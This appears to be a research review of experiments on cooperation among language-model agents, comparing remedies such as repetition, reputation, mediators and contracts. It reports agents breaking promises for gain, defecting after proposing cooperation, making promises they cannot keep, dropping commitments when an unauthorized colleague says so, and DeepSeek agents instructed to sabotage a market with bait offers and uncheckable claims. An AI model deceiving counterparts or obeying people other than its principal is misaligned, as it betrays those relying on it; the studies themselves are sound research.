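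Part of the difference comes from the method. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken only if the contribution missed it by more than 5 tokens or a quarter of the promised amount, whereas Shi's group counted any gap. Seyedin's agents also seem to have written the message and the contribution in a single reply, which would have kept them from hearing the others' promises and then deciding to take advantage of them. But the messages were optional, so these agents could say nothing about their plans, which is closer to how real agents communicate.

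In this game, agents contributed something in 59% of decisions without messages and in 92% with public messages. Claude contributed in every round even without messages, but it doubled its contribution from 10 tokens to 20 when it could talk in public. With only private messages, the average was just 70%, and Gemini contributed less often than with no messages. Four Claude agents also kept a single Qwen agent contributing. Their group contributed 99.5% of the time over all 20 rounds, although groups made up entirely of Qwen agents contributed nothing when they couldn't talk. This is a better result than the lone Llama's, though an agent that gave only one token still counted as contributing.

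In some versions of the game, the agents elected a manager with the power to reward and punish, and candidates privately offered favours in return for votes. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. The same model may treat a private promise about a vote very differently from a public promise about a contribution. The study ran each condition only five times and reports no margins of error, so small differences in its results mean little.

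Messages can also make agents more predictable. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, agents changed their move between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. Most of this effect came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, while messages affected Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 much less. Messages made play significantly less steady in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and background story, all of them with stories about friends or teams.

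A steady agent isn't necessarily honest, since it could promise to cooperate and then defect in every round. But here the messages also made agents cooperate more, and average payoffs rose in all four games. The wording of the messages seems to matter too. Lorè and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. When they removed this pattern while the agents chose their moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents switched moves more often.

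### Newer models, and promises that fail without any deceit

Few published results measure selfish promise-breaking in models released since mid-2026. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes games between GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Mistral agents but gives only examples of kept and broken promises. In one, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which looks more like confusion about the game than a plan to cheat.

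*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that agents running on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models stated before each test how firmly they would follow their rules, and pledged strong compliance in every run. Under pressure, they broke the rules in 6.2%, 2.9% and 5.5% of runs respectively. These rates are low, but because every agent gave the same pledge, the pledges could not be used to predict which runs would involve violations.

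Several other recent studies concern promises that fail although nobody gains from breaking them. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no means of doing so, because it runs only when the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested this with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and the like. When the assistant had no tools and no information about its own limits, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave a faulty reply 45.9% of the time, either promising something they couldn't do or claiming to have done it already. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so 4.4% of the time. (It also served as the judge, so it was marking its own replies.)

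Even with the right tool, all the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and then failed to set one. When no tool existed, a short statement of what the assistant could and couldn't do cut the open models' failures nearly in half.

Neither reputation nor a deposit would directly deter an agent from breaking a promise it has no way of keeping, but they could give its owner a reason to fix the problem. Tang and colleagues also point out that this kind of empty promise is unusually easy to catch, because anyone who knows the agent's tools can tell that it can't deliver as soon as it makes the promise.

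Agents also fail to carry out promises that they could easily keep. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents running simulated businesses kept only 31.5% of the promises in their ordinary emails. They kept 56.9% of the promises in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the widest difference, keeping 29% of its promises in ordinary emails and 83% in misaligned ones.

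Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied an assistant that serves a team in a chat channel. The assistant promises one person to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. When nobody cancelled the promise, GPT-6 Luna failed to carry it out in 36% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 31% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. Sol's failures probably all come from one of the six tasks, in which the request left out the text that the assistant was supposed to post and Sol asked for it.

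Sol was much less reliable when someone told it not to bother keeping its promise. When a colleague of Alice's did so, Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%, mostly without asking Alice. When a manager did so, Sol dropped it every time. This would be a weakness between agents with competing owners, because a rival could make an honest agent break a deal by telling it the deal was off.

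Unlike selfish promise-breaking, this problem has a simple fix. Wei and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions saying that only the person who made a request, or someone that person had named, could cancel it. Sol then almost never dropped a promise on the word of someone without that authority. But GPT-6 Luna handled only 49% of cases correctly with the paragraph alone, and 83% when it also kept a written list of its open promises.

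## Four remedies tested on the same models

Most models break unenforced promises too often for others to rely on them, so it matters which remedy produces the most cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues made the first direct comparison in April 2026. Their benchmark, CoopEval, tested the same six models on the same four dilemmas, first with no remedy and then with repeated play, reputation, mediators or contracts.

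The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered straight away. They played against each other and against copies of themselves, a setup called cross-play. For every remedy except reputation, the researchers ran every possible line-up three times. They prompted each model to maximise its own points, without naming the games.

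| Game | What a player chooses | Points each if all defect | Points each if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | To cooperate or defect, with the same payoffs as before | 1 | 2 |
| Public Goods | Whether to keep 1 point or pay it into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally among three players | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | A price from 2 to 5. Both sellers get the lower price, but if the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets 2 points more and the other 2 less | 2 | 5 |
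| Trust Game | The investor chooses whether to hand over 4 more points, which the trustee's business quadruples. The trustee chooses whether to share the proceeds | 4 | 10 |

In the repeated games, agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and were told there was an 80% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.8). Every game actually ran for 15 rounds, but the researchers gave later rounds less weight to match their lower chance of being reached. In the reputation games, agents got new partners at random each round. In the simple version, they saw their partner's recent games. In the fuller version, they also saw the recent games of the players their partner had met, and of the players those players had met.

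Mediators and contracts applied to games played only once. Each agent first designed a mediator or contract. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and a random draw settled ties. Finally, each agent decided whether to accept the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a contract could give each player who cooperates 2 points from the other player. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

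### Contracts came first and reputation last

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players score 0 when all defect and 1 when all cooperate. An average of 1.5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, becomes a score of 0.5. The scores for each game below come from applying the same scale to their published payoffs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
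|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a remedy, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its decisions outside the Public Goods game, and the other models profited from its cooperation.

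Contracts had a larger lead on average than in most of the individual games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did as well as mediation and only slightly better than repetition, and in the Trust Game repetition did best. Most of their average lead over mediation comes from the Public Goods game, the only one with three players.

Players can also end up with unequal scores even when the average is high, because contracts move points between them. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. The margins of error are wide (0.62 points for Claude), so a few lopsided contracts may account for the difference. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

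### Why theory didn't predict the gap

In theory, all four remedies can sustain full cooperation in these games. Tewolde and colleagues prove this in a single theorem, using strategies much like grim trigger. The experiment's δ of 0.8 was high enough for every game. The Trust Game has the highest threshold, 0.625, because a trustee that keeps everything gains 10 points at once and then loses 6 in each later round. Three rounds of visible history were also enough, since a trustee punished for only three rounds would lose 11.7 points on average, more than the 10 it gained.

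But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every remedy. With contracts, for instance, it can be an equilibrium for nobody to sign. The proof is also weaker for repetition and reputation with short histories, because it allows threats that an agent might not want to carry out.

The remedies also differ in how much an agent has to guess about the others. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Under repetition, cooperating is best only if the partner will reciprocate, and under reputation, only if strangers the agent meets later will read its record and reward cooperation. This probably explains much of the ranking. Another model, GPT-5.2, classified agents' stated reasons for their choices and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of the explanations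 under reputation, far more than under any other remedy.

### What went wrong with reputation

In the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before any agent had a record, every model except the two Gemini models defected 50% to 100% of the time. Agents then defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. Because partners changed each round, one agent's early defection could lead to further defections among agents that had never met it.

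Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so they had little selfish reason to build a good record. They never mentioned reciprocity when explaining their choices under reputation, although they occasionally did when they kept the same partner.

The fuller histories made things worse in all four games, although they should have helped agents tell justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle such information badly, or that the problem may be the prompt format, a nested list in which each past opponent came with its own history.

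They also report that reputation worked better when agents saw fewer rounds, but the evidence is thin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, agents averaged 1.49 points when they saw two rounds, 1.41 when they saw three and 1.42 when they saw four. Agents also earned less when the chance of another round was 90% than when it was 70%, the opposite of what theory predicts, though the decline was steady only with the simple records.

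Reputation could still work for language models despite these results, and some experiments with gossip have found large gains. CoopEval's agents had to interpret raw records without being given a rule for judging others, such as one of the leading eight.

In one extra game, a stag hunt in which full cooperation is worth 5 points, agents averaged 4.96 points with simple reputation records, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without a remedy. The models could evidently use records when they had nothing to gain by cheating a cooperative partner.

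### One good proposal is enough

An agent under mediation or contracts doesn't need to design a good agreement itself, as long as another agent does and the rest recognise that it is good. At least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except for mediators in the Public Goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. Players accepted the winning contract at even higher rates.

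In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, as would 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder because the two players have different roles, but a contract had to set the same payment for both. In that game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

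Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to the winning mediator, even when it was a good one. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice and then picked at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, to simulate what happens when owners copy the agents that earn most. Each of the six models starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, the simulation calculates the average score each model would earn against the current mix, multiplies that model's share by e^(0.1 × score), and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

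Suppose half the agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defect. The cooperators average 1 point and the defectors 2. After one step, the defectors' share rises from 50% to 52.5%. The defectors keep outscoring the cooperators in every later step, so the cooperators eventually almost disappear.

CoopEval's models went through 1,000 such steps. Without a remedy, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as owners would have switched from GPT-4o to models that defected more. With a remedy, the average rose instead, reaching 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. Models that defected or failed to delegate lost the benefits of cooperation, and their shares shrank. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B scored second-best in the original mix but second-worst in the final one.

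This is good evidence that selfish owners would have reason to keep cooperative agents under these three remedies. For repetition, the result depends on the starting mix of agents. With δ at 0.8, an agent playing grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns a total of 10 points against another grim trigger agent and 4 against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 7 against grim trigger and 5 against another defector. Grim trigger therefore spreads only if more than a quarter of the agents already use it. Below that share, the same dynamics lead to universal defection.

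The simulation also only varied the mix of six existing models. It didn't add an agent built to exploit the others, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. It also couldn't include reputation, because the method needs a score for each model against each possible set of opponents, and under reputation an agent's score in one match depends on what everyone did in earlier matches.

### Nobody in CoopEval could lie

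CoopEval's agents couldn't send messages, which is its biggest limitation for judging remedies against deception. Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk on purpose, because defecting remains the dominant action when promises aren't binding. The records were accurate, and the software made every contract payment. The scores therefore measure how much cooperation each remedy produces among selfish agents that can't make false promises or reports. Reputation would presumably have done no better with some false records.

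Ng and Shen (2026) did let agents talk in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two over 200 rounds. They could send private messages, make public announcements, and take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The researchers added up to 16 programs that always cheated as the market ran.

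Honest agents earned 1,556 points each with a mediator that carried out the trade when both sides delegated, compared with 1,209 with messages alone and no extra remedy. They earned slightly less than that baseline with a public reputation score (1,105) or contracts (1,130). But agents in every version could remember how each partner had treated them, so even the group with only messages had the benefits of repeated dealings.

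The contracts in this market were slower and weaker than CoopEval's. Each trade needed a separate proposal and signature, and agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages. They breached 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 points. In CoopEval, a single contract covered the whole game and payments were automatic.

Ng and Shen then replaced the cheating programs with DeepSeek-V3 agents and instructed them to sabotage the market. The most harmful version flooded the market with bait offers, cited real trades, and added claims about the traders' motives that nobody could check. With the mediator in place, honest agents still earned 1,350 points, 13% less than before.

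The researchers ran each version only once, though, and another set of saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Chance could easily explain differences of that size, including the small shortfalls of contracts and reputation. Mediation's 29% advantage over messages alone is more convincing, but it also needs repeating with other models.

### Commitments in a bank run

A later study supports CoopEval's good results for enforced commitments, but not the idea that payments are the best way to get them. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two recent GPT models, Sol and Terra. In one of three simulations, fifteen depositors decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank could survive if most depositors stayed, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a loss.

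Without any commitments, the bank survived in 23% of runs. It survived in 54% when it could pay depositors to promise not to withdraw, 71% with unpaid agreements, and 74% with coalitions that the depositors organised themselves. The software enforced all of these commitments, although depositors could leave an unpaid agreement or a coalition by giving notice. In a similar simulation with lenders, unpaid agreements did best. Paid commitments did not produce the best average outcome in any of the three simulations, because promised payments added to the bank's debts and it could afford only a few.

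The differences between models were just as large. With coalitions, the bank survived only one of five runs with Sol and none with Terra, but all 25 runs with the other five models.

Fu and colleagues didn't test repetition or reputation as separate remedies, so their results can't confirm CoopEval's full ranking. A bank run is closer to a stag hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a depositor who expects everyone else to stay does well by staying. Contracts were also the weakest remedy in CoopEval's stag hunt. When agents mainly need reassurance about each other, a visible commitment may be enough without a payment. The agents in the bank run couldn't lie about their commitments, because the software certified everything they disclosed.

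### Repeated games without talk

Repetition did fairly well in CoopEval, but other experiments suggest that models often cooperate for reasons other than the one the theory gives. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model how it would respond to every possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. But when the researchers varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude and Llama didn't change their strategies.

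The models also mostly kept cooperating when they knew which round was the last. Pal and colleagues had them play games of exactly ten rounds, where backward induction leads to defection from the start. Four of the five models cooperated in all ten rounds, though defecting in the last one would have earned them more whatever their partner did. GPT-5 defected only in the last round. So far, a known last round has reduced cooperation less than theory predicts, but that may change if newer models reason further ahead.

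A small change in instructions can also undo this cooperation. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost all the time. CoopEval's agents had a similar goal but still scored 0.77 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The results may differ because most of CoopEval's agents reasoned step by step, while Pal's had to answer with a single letter.

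Models can also be unforgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. Because the program kept cooperating regardless, GPT-4 earned 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating in every round. But two agents that behave this way can't recover from a single mistake. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

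A long memory makes recovery harder for some models. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play CoopEval's four types of game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, it stayed at 95% or above.

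Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history keeps both agents' past defections visible to them. To test this, they replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the text alone hadn't caused the drop. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. Since 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

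CoopEval's scores for repetition come from agents that saw a record of only three rounds, and changing this to two or four made little difference. Repetition might work less well with far longer records. An agent designer could instead show the model a short summary of past dealings, but that would also make it easier for a cheat to wait until its cheating no longer appeared in the record.

### Do models that reason better cooperate less?

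Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that they did in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

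Four ordinary models contributed on average between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B). OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini giving 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. An agent counted as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer, which o1-mini did 69% of the time, o1-preview did 51% of the time, and the ordinary models never did.

However, within a single model, o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But at high effort its agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishments probably wiped out the gains from cooperating, since each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

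CoopEval suggests that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models has since closed, because ordinary models now defect too. Without a remedy, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both defected whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on the output of reasoning models. The instructions may also matter, since CoopEval told its agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal.

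Cooperation does not consistently rise or fall with newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that it differs across both developers and model generations. In CoopEval, reasoning made little difference when an effective remedy was in place. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it. Under contracts, it scored 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without it.

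## Whether gossip and public records make language models cooperate

In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cooperated only about 41% of the time when they could see simple records of their partners' past games. In other researchers' experiments, agents that could form opinions of each other and pass them on cooperated more than 90% of the time. These experiments differ from CoopEval in several ways, so it is hard to tell what accounts for the higher rate.

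An early experiment had mixed results. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of agents play donation games, in which donors give up resources to help recipients. Donors could see recipients' past behaviour. The richest agents survived into the next generation, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, but results varied between runs of the same model. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, point out that success depended on favourable starting conditions. The games also had a fixed number of rounds, so cooperation was not an equilibrium.

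### Dropping partners that cheat

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents choose their partners as well as judge them. Each agent keeps a short written opinion of every agent it has dealt with or heard about, along with a score from −1 to 1. It keeps a similar note on how others probably see it.

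After each encounter, the agent updates its opinion of its partner and its view of itself, then decides whether to deal with that partner again. It also decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip was hard to believe. The listener then revises its opinion of the agent under discussion and can also stop dealing with that agent. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula.

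Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, residents chose whether to join a scheme to save electricity, which helped the community but was inconvenient for them. The third involved a promise. A trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, the investor handed over money, the money doubled, and the trustee then kept to the proposal or broke it. These are the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

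| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Prompts described half the agents as altruistic and the other half as selfish. Without RepuNet, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 9%, so the altruists could not sustain it by themselves. With RepuNet, the selfish agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, assuming that all agents played equally often. Ren and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, compared with 10% for Qwen3 Plus and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

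Gossip added only two to four percentage points. One likely reason is that the agents rarely used it to warn each other. In the electricity scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Most of the benefit came from each agent keeping an explicit, up-to-date opinion of the partners it had met, which is closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity.

Reputation should be more powerful when agents can choose their partners. Suppose that in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cheats once never finds another partner and earns nothing afterwards. Cooperating is then at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. The threshold is 1/2 when partners stay and defect, because the cheater still earns 1 point a round. Leaving a cheater can also benefit the victim, which earns 2 points a round if it finds a cooperative replacement and only 1 if it stays and defects. An agent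 that leaves also hasn't defected, so it avoids the flaw in image scoring that damages an agent's record when it defects to punish a cheater.

Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and shut out defectors. Their experiment can't show how much this contributed to cooperation, because it had no version in which agents kept reputations but had to accept whichever partner they got, as a buyer with only one possible supplier would. The agents without RepuNet also formed links with each other and still stopped cooperating, so choosing partners is not enough without reputations.

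### Public judgements among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues included no altruists and did not let agents choose their partners. They prompted every agent to care only about its own long-term payoff. In their main game, nine copies of a model took turns as donor and recipient, and no pair met twice. Donors could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral, mockery, complaint or criticism. Later donors could read all the messages.

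The prompts described a game that would continue indefinitely, with each later round counting 1% less than the one before, which has the same effect on the calculation as δ = 0.99. If others help only agents with good reputations, a donor that always helps can expect

−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²).

If an agent refuses at the start, nobody helps it later and it earns 0. Helping therefore earns more than refusing when δ is above 1/5. In practice, the researchers stopped each game after every agent had been the donor four times.

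They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs for each condition. The last column shows a version in which both partners move at once, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. All figures are rates of cooperation:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
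| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 17% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 95% |

DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini behaved much as the theory of reputation predicts. They cooperated when gossip could affect a long future and almost never otherwise. When Zhu and colleagues lowered δ to 0.1, which makes helping unprofitable even with gossip, DeepSeek never cooperated and o4-mini cooperated 1% of the time.

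GPT-4o Mini's 99% is much weaker evidence that reputation works, because the model mostly cooperates regardless. It nearly always cooperated when the last round was known, and always when δ was 0.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, it already cooperated 91% of the time without gossip.

Another problem is that cooperation varied widely between runs with Gemini and Qwen. Their margins of error in the donation game are so wide (22 and 24 percentage points) that some runs must have reached nearly full cooperation while others had hardly any. Vallinder and Hughes also found large differences between runs. We would expect this if early moves push a group towards one of two equilibria, since universal defection is still an equilibrium when agents can gossip. Cooperation can therefore collapse in some groups even when the average across runs is 69%.

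Gossip also helped less in some other settings. In a market where buyers posted reviews, DeepSeek with reasoning supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews, but GPT-4o Mini did so only 13% of the time. In an investment game, Kimi K2 invested nothing whether or not the agents could gossip.

### Why would a selfish agent gossip honestly?

Zhu and colleagues try to prove that honest gossip can support cooperation. They argue that a recipient's report about a donor does not affect the recipient's own future payoff, partly because the two never meet again. A selfish recipient therefore has no reason to prefer either lying or telling the truth.

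In the proof, donors refuse to help anyone with a reported defection, and recipients report every refusal. This rule has the same flaw as image scoring. A donor who refuses to help a known cheat is also reported, so the donor would do better to help. Using one of the leading eight rules instead could probably preserve the conclusion, but agents would have to follow a more complicated rule.

Lin and colleagues trained an agent, a neural network rather than a language model, to decide both whom to help and what to report about others. When each pair met only once, its score fell from 99% to 79% of the level for full cooperation. It still chose carefully whom to help, but it gave everyone the same report. What it reported about a partner no longer had much effect on how that partner treated it, so it had little incentive to vary its reports.

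The other agents here already followed fixed rules, and learning to cooperate through reputation is even harder when they don't. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning agents failed to develop cooperation unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

Language models need no such help, probably because their training data contains so much about gossip and reputation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, most models praised donors that helped, and the reasoning models mostly criticised those that refused. In one case, o4-mini wrote that praising a donor would support a norm of generosity and so raise its own future payoff. That slightly overestimates the effect of a single message, but the habit is useful to the group. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend partly on such assumptions from training. Further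 training purely for an agent's own score might remove the habit, as it removed cooperation in Piche and colleagues' experiments, but none of these studies tested this.

### How models use a stranger's record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat a stranger differently because of its record. The five open models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters. Two were instruction-tuned, meaning trained mainly to follow requests (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B), and three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). Each model played single rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing the partner's recent moves and a public score from −5 to 5.

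Even small models evidently respond to a partner's reputation. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners that scored 3 or above than with those that scored −3 or below. For the instruction-tuned models, the gap was 37 points.

The agents responded much less to their own records than to their opponents'. Half the prompts described the agent's move as anonymous, and the other half warned that it would go on a public record for future opponents to see. The warning raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the instruction-tuned ones. Reputation deters cheating only if agents try to protect their own records, so punishing others for bad ones isn't enough. The small effect may be partly reasonable, since the agents played only one round and the future opponents never appeared.

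The experiment also can't show whether reputation increased cooperation overall or only directed it towards better partners, because Jung and colleagues included just ten rounds without any information about the partner, too few for a reliable baseline. The averages cover only two or three models each, so the gap between the two types may be due to particular models. In a separate test with repeated games, for example, Olmo hardly distinguished generous opponents from exploitative ones, though Qwen clearly did.

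### Why the results conflict

These are the main differences between CoopEval and the two studies in which reputation did well:

| | CoopEval | Ren and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' goals | Own points | Half selfish, half altruistic | Own long-term payoff |
| Choice of partners | No | Yes | No |
| What agents know about others | Records of recent games | Own opinions and gossip | Public messages that judge each donor |
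| Can reports be false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models in a group | Six different ones | Copies of one | Copies of one |

False reports can't explain CoopEval's low scores, because its records were always accurate. Zhu and colleagues' agents sometimes got the facts wrong even when nobody had told them to deceive. Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when it had refused, and Qwen condemned one that had helped. Cooperation was still higher than in CoopEval. (Agents that spread false gossip on purpose are a more serious test.)

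Zhu and colleagues got high cooperation without altruists or partner choice, so these aren't essential either, though they may account for some of RepuNet's success. Ren and colleagues never tested a group of only selfish agents, so it isn't clear whether cooperation would have started without the altruists.

The stakes look like a better explanation at first. Suppose an agent thinks the others will either all reward a good record or all defect regardless. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, it should start by cooperating only if it thinks the chance that they reward a good record is above 25%. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, it risks 1 point to gain about 198, so a 0.5% chance is enough.

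But Zhu and colleagues also ran their game with δ at 0.5. Helping then risks 1 point to gain 2, so an agent must believe the gain is more than 33% likely for helping to be worthwhile, a stricter requirement than CoopEval's. The eight models still cooperated 66% of the time on average, down from 86%. DeepSeek with reasoning cooperated 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%, but Llama's rate fell from 94% to 1%. The stakes therefore matter a great deal for some models, but they don't explain most of the gap between the two studies.

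The form of the information probably matters more. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single mark, 1 or 0. When the prompts didn't explain what the marks meant, average cooperation fell from 86% to 43%, and o4-mini's fell from 98% to 20%. One of o4-mini's explanations was that a mark nobody could interpret couldn't benefit it later. When the prompts explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, the average rose back to 77%, and o4-mini's rate to 99%.

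So agents seem to need a shared understanding of what counts as a good or bad reputation. Zhu and colleagues also argue that marks can't fully replace verbal gossip, because four models did worse with marks even when they knew what the marks meant. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could produce even the largest drop, Qwen's from 69% to 36%, in five runs.

Other results fit this explanation. Ren and colleagues' agents cooperated far less when they heard gossip but didn't turn it into opinions. In CoopEval, longer histories made cooperation worse, which makes more sense if agents lacked a way of judging information than if they lacked the information itself. The comparison isn't exact, because CoopEval's records showed plainly who had cooperated and who had defected. But its agents still had to work out for themselves whether a past defection was cheating or fair punishment, and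 guess how strangers would judge their own defections.

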